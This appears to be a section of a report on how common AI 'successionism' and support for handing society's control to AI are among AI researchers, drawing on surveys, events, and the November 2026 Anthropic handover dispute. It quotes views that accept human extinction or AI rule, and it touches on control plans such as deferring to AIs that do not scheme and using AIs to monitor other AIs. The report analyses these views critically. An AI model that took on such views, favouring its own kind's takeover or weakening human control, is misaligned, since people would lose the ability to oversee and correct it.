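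Those interviews show what sort of AI a guest could imagine handing the future to, but a tally of guests for and against wouldn't mean much. Faggella picks the guests himself, and asking what would make an AI a worthy successor assumes that some AI could be one. A guest can answer by setting conditions without wanting anyone to build such an AI. For example, one might say that it would have to be conscious, wiser than any human and kind enough to look after us for as long as we cared to stay. That guest has accepted a hypothetical handover, but may think that no real AI will ever meet the conditions, and doesn't sound like a successionist. Another guest would sound like one if they required only that a worthy successor be conscious and didn't mind what happened to us.

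The New York event is also the main basis for the strongest published claim about how common successionism is. Sigal Samuel, who was there for Vox, wrote in May 2026 that "this is not a fringe view" and that it was becoming highly influential. In support, she reported that attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, and think tanks that directly shape the US government's AI policy.

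Their attendance shows that people from these organisations were interested enough to come, but not that they agreed. A lab employee might have come out of curiosity, or because a friend was going. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, also attended and told the room he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Samuel disagrees with the successionists, and in her article she calls for a new humanism to oppose them.

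Samuel describes the attendees as part of a subculture of AI successionists, but not all of them called themselves successionists. Some were transhumanists, who hope to keep some version of humanity going in a much altered form. Others wanted our descendants to leave humanity behind altogether. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that AI should work out how best to merge with humans, and that we should then let it control its own evolution and ours. He expected only a select group of people to make it through, but he still wanted some people, or something descended from them, to be part of what came next.

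A couple of dozen guests went on to the balcony, and Samuel had agreed to name only the keynote speakers. She describes the views of only one person from an AI company, the researcher who was okay with humans not surviving at all. So there was at least one successionist at the major AI companies, but readers can't calculate a percentage because the article doesn't include how many lab employees attended or what the others thought. The guest list also wouldn't show how many successionists stayed home or weren't invited.

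Samuel also argues that influential people in technology have come to support e/acc. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, added "e/acc" to his profile on social media and put money into Verdon's company, which is trying to make highly efficient computers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once posted to Verdon, "you cannot outaccelerate me." These are reasonable signs that e/acc was fashionable, but Altman's post is a boast about speed, and Tan could have invested to make money. Neither example includes a statement that humans may die out.

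Even if all of these people were successionists, the view could be both fringe and influential, as Bengio pointed out. The presence of think-tank staff who shape policy is very weak evidence of how many engineers agree.

According to Vox, after Carson spoke up for AI as a tool at the symposium, Faggella called him a brave man and told him that this was "probably the only room in the country" where a majority would disagree with him. If Faggella was even roughly right, most people at any AI lab would side with Carson. He was a host teasing a guest, and he can't have surveyed opinion elsewhere. But he spends a lot of time with people who take successionism seriously, and as its leading promoter he might have been expected to exaggerate its support.

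The remark doesn't strictly contradict Samuel's claim. If 20% of a lab's researchers were successionists, few people would call the view fringe there, and Carson would still have the majority on his side. People can also disagree with Carson without being successionists. The biologist, who wanted AI to direct human evolution, presumably disagreed with him, and so would someone who wanted humans to live on under the rule of a benevolent machine. Faggella was guessing about a broader group than successionists, and he thought even that group was a majority only among people he had invited himself.

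## What do surveys of AI researchers ask, and what do they leave out?

Faggella could only guess what people outside his symposium thought. A survey can replace such guesses with a count, because surveyors choose whom to invite before they know what anyone thinks. AI researchers have answered many surveys, some with thousands of respondents, but none of the main ones has produced a figure for how many would find it acceptable for AI to replace humanity. The closest questions are about how likely extinction is, what worries researchers most and how fast AI should advance.

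### Extinction as an example of "extremely bad"

The longest-running series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In the summer of 2022, Grace and colleagues wrote to researchers who had recently published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them (17%) took part. For the October 2023 round, they added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to around 20,000 people. They received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%.

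Both rounds included a question about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as machines that, without help, can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that such machines would exist at some point and divide 100% among five outcomes for their overall long-run impact on humanity. The outcomes were "extremely good" (for example, a surge in human flourishing), mildly good, neutral, mildly bad and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

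In 2023 the median probability for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%.

The last option combines an event with a judgement about it that most people would accept but successionists dispute. Two successionists could therefore understand the question correctly and still rate humanity's replacement in opposite ways. One might take "impact on humanity" literally, decide that dying out is about the worst thing that can happen to a species, and choose "extremely bad" while being quite content with the outcome. Another might choose "extremely good" because they think leaving behind a civilisation of wise, happy machines would be the best thing humanity ever did.

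Surveys of AI researchers have had the same judgement built into their wording for more than a decade. Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they reported that the experts saw about a one in three chance of advanced AI turning out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. In 2019 another team offered 524 conference authors the same five outcomes that Grace and colleagues use, and the median probability for the worst one was 2%.

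### One form, three researchers

Suppose a researcher divides up the 100% like this:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Extremely good | 25% |
| On balance good | 35% |
| More or less neutral | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% |

At least three very different people could have filled in that form. Ana thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone, and she dreads it. Ben also puts extinction at 5%, but he is a successionist and wouldn't mind. He entered it under "extremely bad" because the question was about what is good or bad for humanity. Chloe, also a successionist, thinks there is a 25% chance that AI will replace us. She put 20 of those points under "extremely good" because she expects that the AIs would probably be conscious and happy, and the other five under "extremely bad" for the chance that they would feel nothing.

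The median for "extremely bad" would be 5% whether the researchers in the field were all like Ana, all like Ben or all like Chloe. The 2023 median is therefore compatible with any share of successionists, from none of the field to all of it.

Each respondent also got one of three questions about extinction. One asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Because that wording doesn't describe the outcome as bad, Chloe would answer 25%, and the gap between that and her 5% for "extremely bad" would be a clue to her views. The overall results show a gap in the same direction. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, while between 41% and 51%, depending on the question, gave extinction or disempowerment roughly that chance or more.

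The gap is not a reliable count of Chloes. Some respondents may regard permanent disempowerment as only "on balance bad", particularly if they picture people living comfortably under it. The answers were also inconsistent in ways that have nothing to do with values. One version of the question asked only about extinction or disempowerment that results from humans being unable to control AI. The group that got it gave a median of 10%, while a different group gave a median of 5% for the general version, which covers that outcome and others. Inconsistency on that scale could easily explain the whole gap.

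Grace and colleagues have put the anonymised answers online, so someone could list the respondents whose two answers don't match. That list would mix possible successionists with people who filled in the form in a hurry. It would also leave out Ben, because his answers match.

In an FAQ about the survey, Grace acknowledges that it isn't entirely clear what extremely bad outcomes respondents have in mind. The extinction questions deliberately include disempowerment because the surveyors were interested in anything that would effectively be the end of humanity. That makes sense for a survey about risk, but a count of successionists has to distinguish a world without people from one in which people have lost control, and these questions combine the two.

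Another of the 2023 questions, which 1,345 people answered, was about how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. In one scenario, AI systems with the wrong goals became very powerful and reduced the role of humans in making decisions. It's hard to tell from the answers who would be glad to see humans step aside. Even someone who would be glad could worry about AI with the "wrong goals", and a researcher who thinks powerful AI is two centuries away could answer "no concern". Grace and colleagues also say they can't tell whether people were rating how disastrous a scenario would be, how likely it was, or both.

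These answers are three years old. The group ran another round in 2024, but Grace's FAQ, published on the AI Impacts blog on October 31, 2025, still listed the results as "coming soon". The new results are unlikely to settle much about successionism, because Grace notes that the questions have stayed almost identical from year to year.

The more recent *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defined disaster more clearly. It asked 272 experts to judge 24 risks from AI, and counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a greater than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. Successionists and their opponents can agree on whether a million people have died, so a threshold like this is better than "extremely bad" for finding out what people expect,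 though no better for finding out which outcomes they would accept.

### What worries researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey that a team at University College London (UCL) ran in June and July 2024. The team deliberately avoided asking for forecasts of catastrophe. They collected authors' names from 43,325 AI papers posted since 2020 on a site where researchers share work before peer review, emailed a random sample of 99,516 authors, and analysed 4,260 responses. About 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

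The most useful question for this report was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" It was open-ended, and 3,718 people answered it. One member of the team sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories. After discussion, the team cut these to 51, including one for answers that didn't fit anywhere else, and then assigned every answer by hand to up to three categories.

Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%. About 126 people (3.4%) named existential risk, a category with the sample answer "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction". Another 1.0% worried about humans losing agency or meaning.

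The other 96% or so may still mind the prospect of extinction. Researchers had to choose one thing, and they could have good reasons to choose something else. A researcher may think extinction is impossible or very far off. Someone who puts its probability at 5% may still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. People who are at peace with extinction would also choose something else, and we can't tell from the answers who they are.

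The question asked about worries, so unsurprisingly the reported categories don't include one for people who welcome replacement. A successionist who feared that people would halt AI development would probably have fallen under "slowing progress", which got 1.0%, or about 37 people. But the sample answer in that category is that development "may get stalled after some years", which many researchers would regret for reasons unrelated to successionism. A successionist with no worries would have fallen under "nothing", which got 1.4%, but the sample answer there, "Nothing, it's just a software", is close to the opposite of a successionist view.

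In the same survey, 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The surveyors didn't define AGI, but it usually means AI that can do most of what people can do. Believing that such AI is coming is much weaker than believing that it will take over or replace us, so the 51% figure doesn't measure fatalism about being replaced or taken over. Those who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, against 1% of those who didn't think AGI inevitable). Because the belief goes with enthusiasm in some people and fear in others, it can't be used as a measure of approval.

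Luye Bao and co-authors grouped 2,352 AI scientists by how they saw AI's risks and benefits, in a study that O'Donovan and colleagues summarise. Only 0.2% fell into the group called "indifferent", meaning they had no strong feelings about AI's effects. Their views on who should come after us are unknown, so the 0.2% also can't be read as the share of scientists who don't care whether humans or AIs inherit the future.

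The UCL team's question about the overall balance of AI's benefits and risks has the same gap. About 87% of researchers thought that the benefits outweigh the risks or roughly equal them. A successionist who counts the happiness of future machines as a benefit could agree, and so could someone who looks forward to better cancer drugs.

### Who answers, and who refuses

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of the roughly 20,000 people whom Grace's team invited to take its survey in 2023. He declined after reading the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective and that wording them that way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence.

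O'Donovan and colleagues make the related complaint that asking AI researchers for probabilities treats them as people with special access to the future, and that the resulting numbers conceal how varied and unsure their views are. O'Donovan and colleagues also note that the organisation behind the forecasting survey focuses on existential risk.

Grace replied to both kinds of criticism in the FAQ. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and half of the respondents saw questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. About 95% of people who answered at least one question reached the end, so hardly anyone can have quit partway through because they objected to the questions. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median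 for extinction or disempowerment as everyone else, so a large turnout of dedicated safety researchers can't explain that figure.

Grace also defends the 15% response rate. The team paid respondents ($50 each, according to the FAQ) and sent many reminders, and one analysis found that surveys sent to more than 20,000 people can be expected to get a response rate of around 10%. Grace contrasts the 15% with the UCL survey's 4%.

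That contrast is a bit unfair, because the two figures measure different things. Grace's 15% covers everyone who entered any answer, and 14% got to the last question. The 4% for UCL covers only the 4,260 responses that O'Donovan's team analysed, after excluding about a fifth of the completed ones. The UCL team reports that 7.6% of the people invited started the survey, and about 5.3% finished it. Whether we compare the people who started or those who finished, Grace's response rate was still roughly two to two and a half times as high, but most of the people invited to either survey never answered.

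Grace's defence is convincing for the extinction median. The median would still have been 5% even if the least worried 5% of respondents had quit early and the least worried 5% of those remaining had skipped the extinction question.

The share of people who hold a rare view is much easier to shift than the median. Five per cent is in the middle of Critch's range for AI developers, so the dropouts who make no difference to the median could, in principle, include every successionist in the sample. The people who never replied matter even more. Suppose 2% of researchers are successionists and a surveyor asks the right question. If successionists are twice as likely as their colleagues to answer, they will make up 3.9% of respondents, and if they are half as likely, about 1%.

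The error could go in either direction. A successionist might be eager to discuss the far future, or might share Dietterich's distaste for a survey with so much about catastrophe in it. In 2024 Grace gave people who declined an easy way to explain why. Only 12 out of tens of thousands did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. So some people do refuse because of their opinions, but 12 replies are far too few to show how many.

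### Moral standing is a different question

Other surveys are about what AIs might deserve, which seems closer to successionism but is a separate question. In 2025, for example, Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and co-authors reported what AI researchers think about AI consciousness and moral status. A researcher who says that some future AI would have moral standing means that its interests would count, so it would be wrong to make it suffer for no good reason. Someone can believe this without wanting AIs to replace humans, just as most people believe it about dogs without wanting dogs to replace us.

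To be a successionist, someone who thinks AIs have moral standing would also have to believe, at a minimum, that the AIs' interests outweigh ours, or that the end of humanity would be no great loss as long as someone remained to enjoy the universe. Many people who grant AIs moral standing would reject both of those claims. Some would conclude instead that if AIs can suffer, nobody should be making them by the million.

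A successionist also doesn't need to believe that AIs are conscious. The researcher on the New York balcony could have said that the human spirit would live on in AIs whether or not he thought they would feel anything. A survey that measured successionism by belief in AI consciousness might therefore miss him, and it would count many people who only want to treat AIs kindly.

### How much does support for slowing down rule out?

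*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development. At first sight, this looks like strong evidence against widespread successionism, since people who want AI to replace humans would presumably want its development to speed up.

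Support for slowing down was lower in the earlier surveys. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked respondents what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. 5% chose "much slower" and 30% "somewhat slower", while 27% preferred the current speed, 23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster". In the following year's UCL survey, four in ten respondents said that AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% favoured pushing ahead (Tech Brew, 2025). The three surveys' questions are too different to show how far opinion has moved, and the size of the majority in the newest survey also depends on whom the surveyors invited and who replied.

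If every successionist wanted AI to advance as fast as possible, the share of successionists among respondents could be no higher than the 16% who chose "much faster" in 2023 or the 29% who wanted speed in 2024. These limits don't narrow Critch's range of 1% to 10%, which is entirely below them. The true share would also be far below the limits, because most people who want faster progress probably want it for the reasons Jasmine Sun heard from lab researchers, such as curing diseases and making things cheaper.

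Some successionists would also prefer to go slowly. Those who care what kind of AI replaces us, such as people who talk about a "worthy successor", have a strong reason not to rush, because haste might fill the universe with machines that feel nothing. Others might be content for humanity to end in a thousand years but want to see their grandchildren grow up first. The definition of successionism also includes people who merely find replacement acceptable, and they may be in no hurry for it.

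Let *p* be the share of researchers who are successionists, and *s* the fraction of those successionists who favour slowing or stopping. In the November survey, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping, so the successionists who don't, *p*(1 − *s*), must make up less than half of all researchers. That means *p* is less than 0.5/(1 − *s*). If no successionists favour slowing or stopping, the limit is 50%. If a quarter of them do, it rises to about 67%, and if half of them do, there is no limit. Nobody has suggested that half of AI researchers are successionists, so even the 50% limit doesn't rule out any share that people believe is correct.

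The result is still some evidence of the general mood. Most researchers who want to slow or stop frontier AI are presumably afraid of what it might do to people, so the result would be surprising if most of the field were happy for people to disappear. But it doesn't help determine whether 1% or 10% of researchers hold successionist views.

Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts included a more pointed question about timing, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reproduces: "Which best describes your position on when we should build AGI?" The experts could choose never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible. This question is about what people want, whereas most of the other questions are about what they expect. Someone who wants AI to replace humans would surely not choose "never", but they could choose any of the other three answers, and so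 could someone who expects AGI to be a very useful tool. None of the options addresses what should happen to humans once AGI exists.

Most of these surveys mainly cover conference authors and university researchers. The best recent evidence about whether frontier lab employees support slowing down is a petition. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The statement warns of a real risk that AI's capabilities will outpace our ability to understand or control it, so someone who hoped machines would take over would have had little reason to sign.

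It's harder to tell what their colleagues who didn't sign think, since they may have disagreed, disliked one of the sentences, or been away that week. The signatories asked for the means to slow down if necessary, which is a weaker request than slowing down now. So the petition is decent evidence about the views of 1,171 people, but it doesn't show what share of the labs' staff would be happy for AI to replace humanity.

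For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier labs and universities in August and September 2025. They discussed what happens when AI automates AI research, which is close to the topic of succession, but 25 people is a small sample for finding a rare view. Even if they had picked the 25 at random and asked each one about human replacement, and 5% of such researchers were successionists, the chance of finding none would have been more than one in four.

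## How does the count change if it includes people who would hand control to AI?

The main surveys of AI researchers don't include a question about handover either. But people argued about it publicly in November 2026, and some of them made bolder claims about how many people favor it than anyone had made about successionism.

In her November 11 essay, Teslo separates successionism from support for handing control to AI. She writes that successionism doesn't seem like "a popular or common position", though she has overheard people say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them, which is almost exactly this report's definition. She also quotes the writer Ginevra Lily Davis, who describes humans as an "intermediary step" and thinks our purpose might be to create our successors. Teslo says most people want humanity to survive, but she found support for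 handover "alarmingly common" among them, including some who work on humanity's survival for a living.

Her impression of successionism agrees with what Lanier and Jasmine Sun reported, and is more recent. She had some reason to move past the subject quickly, since her essay is a warning about handover. But she clearly finds successionism appalling, so she would probably have said so if half the people she met had been successionists.

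### Where the 30–40% comes from

In the LessWrong post *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) attributes to Teslo the most specific estimate in the debate, that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover and that support is even more common inside the AI companies. Many readers saw this estimate second-hand. If it's right, support for handover in the safety community is at least three times as common as successionism among AI developers, even at the top of Critch's range.

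Teslo published her essay only three weeks after moving to San Francisco, and the first-hand evidence she describes is what people told her and what she overheard in that time. If she had discussed handover with 40 people from the safety community and 14 had supported it, the 95% confidence interval for the share of supporters would run from roughly 20% to 50%, even if the 40 were a random sample. They wouldn't be, because someone new to a city meets people through friends and at events, and she would best remember the people who brought up an AI god.

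It is also unclear what counts as support. Teslo writes that many people see giving a benevolent AI control over humanity as "one of the better outcomes", but a person who thinks the main alternatives are extinction and a permanent dictatorship could rank it that highly and still want something else. The lab employee who told her that rule by an AI was "not my preferred outcome" seems to have been in that position.

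Suppose that out of 100 safety researchers, 10 want to hand control to AI. Another 25 don't want a handover but expect one, and would prefer it to dying. The count is 35% if it includes everyone who describes a handover as an acceptable result, and 10% if it includes only those who want it.

This could also explain why the claim about the companies doesn't fit Sun's impression in June that few lab researchers were content for AIs to make most of society's decisions. Many of the researchers she interviewed at length were fatalistic. If Teslo met similar people and took their resignation for support, both women could be describing the same labs accurately. Opinion may also have shifted between June and November, when many insiders came to believe superintelligence was close. If the two do disagree about the labs, Sun's judgement is better founded.

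Williams makes a similar claim about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its members are influential in AI safety and at the frontier labs, especially Anthropic. Williams calls handover "mainstream" among them and cites an October essay for the details. A few weeks after that essay, Williams made a milder complaint in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026), that the movement is "too open to handing the future to AI".

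Neither phrase can be turned into a percentage. Vegetarianism is mainstream in London, though most Londoners eat meat. A view can become mainstream in a movement while most members remain undecided, because its best-known writers defend it or because members can admit to it without losing friends. Williams also wants humanists to replace effective altruists as leaders on AI, and that case is easier to make if handover is popular among effective altruists.

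### What supporters would accept

Teslo found it hard to get a concrete account of how handover would work. She starts with "Against Against Handover", an essay by Scott Alexander, who writes the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten. The essay describes several versions of handover, and Teslo understands Alexander to favour the fifth, titled "God". In that version, people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned (it reliably wants what they would want it to want), and let it choose a direction "for itself and for humanity". Alexander suggests prompting it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

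Someone who agrees with this accepts that people will give up the final say over everything, including how they are governed, but only to an AI that has been checked. They also expect humans to still exist afterwards. A useful follow-up question would be what should happen if the AI, after looking into it, decided that there should be no more humans. Supporters who replied that the AI would presumably know best are successionists, while those who replied that this would prove the AI had never been aligned are not.

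The count also depends on how it treats the condition that the AI's benevolence can be verified. Teslo doubts that anyone could ever verify it. A researcher might share her doubt and still agree with Alexander about what to do if verification were possible. That researcher would support handover in principle but oppose every actual proposal for it, much like a guest of Faggella's who lists conditions for a worthy successor that no real machine will meet.

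Other people in AI safety have a more practical reason for giving AIs authority. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* predicts that companies will find it harder and harder to compete without leaving decisions to AIs, and that sufficiently capable AIs will be impossible to control. One of the main strategies for handling the risk is therefore to defer to AIs almost completely. They would do nearly all the work of developing more capable and better aligned successors, deal with outside dangers and make the strategic decisions. The proposal calls for AIs only slightly more capable than this job requires, and it depends on their not scheming against us.

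That is a great deal of authority, but it is for managing the risks from AI. Someone could favour it as the least dangerous way through a few bad years without having decided who should run society afterwards. It counts as handover in the sense used here only if it is meant to last and extends to deciding society's direction.

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes between whether we should hand control to AIs and which AIs we should choose if we do. It argues that if we hand over control, we should choose AIs that think carefully about ethics, because otherwise we might lock in this century's moral mistakes. A person can accept that and still think that handing over control at all would be bad. An interviewer who heard only that person's views on which AIs would make the best rulers could easily miss the distinction and wrongly count them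 as favoring a handover.

### The quarrel over Anthropic

On November 22, Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, posted on X that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Three days later, *Scoop*, an Axios article by Mills (2026), reported that a "common view inside Anthropic" was that people should give up "some decision-making power" to superintelligent AI. Mills also wrote that "some employees" had reached a "consensus" about safely giving such systems authority instead of fighting to keep control. They thought humanity would do this, "and in many cases should". She attributed this to unnamed people familiar with internal discussions.

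This is rare testimony about the staff of a frontier lab, but it is hard to get a number from it. A consensus could be shared by 30 of Anthropic's roughly 3,000 employees or by 1,500. The phrase "will, and in many cases should" combines a forecast with approval, so the group may include people who expect this outcome but dread it.

The weaker claim, about giving AI "some decision-making power", covers nearly everyone. Mowshowitz (2026), in the blog post *Being Against Handoverism*, called this framing uncharitable because AIs will of course make some decisions, and the AI writing code for him at that moment already was. Mills had described "top AI executives" as pushing back against Anthropic, and Mowshowitz wrote that this phrase was largely code for a talking point that often comes from OpenAI. If he's right, some of the pressure behind the story came from a competitor of Anthropic.

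Mills also mentioned an Anthropic slide that came out in a lawsuit, which described the company's vision for a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz traces it to a 2023 presentation and doubts that it went through full corporate approval. The words do sound like handing control to AI, but it's unclear how many people at Anthropic agreed with them, then or since.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on X the same day. He denied believing that people should "surrender human free will" to AI, and called the suggestion absurd. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he complained that the article had blurred the distinction between letting AI govern society and letting it do a whole task by itself, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its reporting.

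The words he rejected came from the headline, which was about "surrendering human free will". That goes much further than letting AI make some decisions, and further even than the view Mills attributed to some of the staff. So his denial doesn't contradict what her sources told her. Even if every Anthropic employee wanted AI to make some decisions, and a few hundred wanted it to have lasting authority, the chief executive could still want neither free will nor democracy to suffer.

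Williams doesn't believe him. In Williams's view, support for handover is a reasonable inference from what Amodei has written and from the "much more explicit statements" of other leaders at Anthropic. Those other leaders' statements are evidence about the people who made them, and a chief executive can disagree with his colleagues. That leaves Amodei's own words. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post didn't address several earlier remarks, which Mills had listed:

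- In February 2026 he said that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake. This is approval, but Mills reports that supporters of the idea use self-driving cars as their example, and a car that drives itself isn't in charge of where society goes.
- In November 2024 he said that AI systems would lead research groups and would be "ordering humans" around. That was a prediction about laboratories.
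- In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he described a possible economy in which AIs hand out resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people. This comes closest to handover, since whoever decides what everyone gets has a lot of authority. But he offered it as one possibility, and added that the AIs' judgements could derive from human values.

Amodei has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions than an AI would. Mowshowitz, who is critical of the labs' plans, found Amodei's denial consistent with everything else he knew Amodei had said in public. The remarks that Mills collected show that Amodei is enthusiastic about automation and has speculated once about something like handover, but they don't show that he is lying.

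In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) raises a different objection, that Amodei can't claim to favour a democratic approach while racing to build machines that replace people, because nobody voted for that and nobody would. This may be a good argument against Anthropic, but it is about what the company is doing to everyone else, and a count of people who support handover has to be based on what they want.

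### What a denial is worth

OpenAI's leaders agreed with Wang. Earlier in November, Sam Altman said that if curing cancer meant losing "all agency and control and voice in the future", that was "a terrible sales pitch". At a *New York Times* event the same month, with OpenAI's president Greg Brockman beside him on stage, he called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea".

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the head of AI at Meta, all publicly rejected handover within a few weeks. They may well have meant it, but they also had strong reasons to say it. Williams describes handover as extremely unpopular with the public, and Mills reports that some AI leaders were privately annoyed by talk of turning decisions over to AI because it was feeding a political backlash. Anthropic had gone public only a week before the article came out. Amodei himself accused unnamed rivals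 of using phrases like "human control and agency" as "vibes-based commercial and political positioning".

Whether the leaders were sincere hardly matters for estimating what employees think. Amodei would have had the same strong reasons to write that post whether 3% or 30% of Anthropic's staff supported handover, though perhaps more urgency at 30%. The post therefore can't help distinguish between those two possibilities.

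The denials commit the companies to a position that employees and regulators can later quote back at them. They also show that the leaders consider handover too unpopular to defend. The leaders are few enough to list by name, and their public statements are at least some evidence of what they believe. But no chief executive can deny a belief on behalf of thousands of other people, and none of the three seems to have tried. Amodei wrote about his own beliefs, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight, which describes the model rather than the beliefs of the staff.

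Denials from researchers are slightly more informative, because researchers hear their colleagues talk informally. Mowshowitz cites two. Jan Leike, who joined Anthropic in 2024 to work on alignment, has rejected the idea of a "silent consensus" for handover. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has worked on safety at OpenAI, thinks humans should keep control over AIs. Two named researchers don't settle the question when the number of unnamed sources is unknown, but their views make it less likely that everyone at these companies favors handover.

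### Having no other plan

The phrase "silent consensus" comes from Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He told Mills that it was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", and added, "People don't always think it's good. Some people do." That makes his claim mostly about what people expect. It would still be true if 80% of safety researchers expected humans to hand over control and only one in ten of those was pleased about it.

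Mowshowitz suggests why a company could be heading for handover when few of its people want it. He thinks most AI companies and their leaders know that handover is deeply unwanted and a poor solution, but don't have a better one. In his view, they talk about doing something democratic and hope to figure it out later with the help of wiser AIs. He summarizes this as "The Plan is No Plan." The only less bad alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI.

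One of his examples is Barak, who wants people to use AI to monitor other AIs and to keep the well-behaved ones far enough ahead that the others can't endanger the world. He also thinks that on the present path this will fail and humans will quickly lose control. The plan could work only if something limited how fast AI advances, and Mowshowitz points out that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce such a limit.

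It would clearly be wrong to count Barak as a supporter of handover. A man who saves nothing for retirement may end up poor, and his children can reasonably be angry with him, but he doesn't want to be poor. Similarly, a critic can claim that OpenAI or Anthropic is on course to hand society over to machines, but that claim doesn't show how many of its employees want this.

Some people who would hand control to AI apparently don't want to. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Teslo recalls telling a *New York Times* reporter that some people in San Francisco want an external force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. That fits the petition for ways to pace AI research, which more than a thousand lab employees had signed in July. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote that it is easy to oppose handing off control in principle, but that organisations end up bringing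 it about faster whatever they set out to do. He sounded helpless about this but may have been relaxed about it, so classifying him would require knowing whether he minds.

### Humans transformed into something else

These critics worried about people who would keep humans alive but powerless. Torres had already complained in October that talk of "AI successionism" overlooked a different and, in Torres's view, much larger group: people who want posthumans to replace our biological species, but want those posthumans to be altered versions of ourselves. They hope to merge with machines or upload their minds to computers, and many strongly object to being displaced by an AI built from scratch. Torres believes that most people who share what Torres calls the dominant Silicon Valley worldview think this way.

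Torres's examples include Altman and Amodei. Torres says that Altman doesn't appear to be an AI successionist, but that he has argued people will have to merge with machines to survive superintelligence, and has signed up with a company to have his brain digitised if he dies too soon. Amodei has written that uploaded minds might someday help humanity "transcend its physical limitations", while warning of the risks. So both men could have been sincere when they rejected handover in November and still belong on Torres's list.

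The complaint is partly reasonable. An engineer who hopes that everyone will be software by 2200, with no biological people left, wants the human species as biologists define it to end. Under the definition used here, he counts as a successionist only if an uploaded person is an AI and no longer a human, and he would say that he is neither dying out nor being replaced. A newspaper reader might reasonably want to know how many such engineers there are.

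But Torres also wants to include people who would let ordinary humans carry on. Torres distinguishes a "replacement view", in which posthumans take our place, from a "coexistence view", in which the two live side by side, and argues that coexistence is totally implausible because posthumans would have no use for us and would want the resources we use, so we would soon be gone. On that reasoning, wanting posthumans at all is much the same as wanting human extinction.

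The claim that these people's hopes would lead to human extinction is a forecast, and they don't share it. Someone who hopes to live for a thousand years as a computer program while others remain biological has not agreed to the others' deaths. If critics can add people to the count by arguing that their hopes would lead to extinction, the total will depend mainly on how pessimistic the critics are. The same reasoning would count everyone who supports handing control to AI as a successionist, since it's easy to argue that an all-powerful AI would eventually stop keeping us alive.

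### How far the share moves

The table starts with the strict definition and widens it in different ways. The rows overlap, so the shares can't be added up, and the shares don't all describe the same group.

| Who counts | Group | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| People who accept AI replacing humanity, even if humans die out | AI developers | 1% to 10%, on Critch's guess |
| People indifferent to AIs making most of society's decisions, or in favour of it | Frontier lab researchers | Not common and not a majority, according to Sun |
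| People who support handover | AI safety community | 30% to 40%, the estimate that Williams attributes to Teslo |
| People who expect handover, whether or not they like it | AI safety circles | "Extraordinarily common", as Ball told Mills |
| People who want posthumans to take over from our species | Those who share the dominant Silicon Valley worldview | Most of them, according to Torres |
| People who would let AI make some decisions | Anyone in AI | Nearly everyone |

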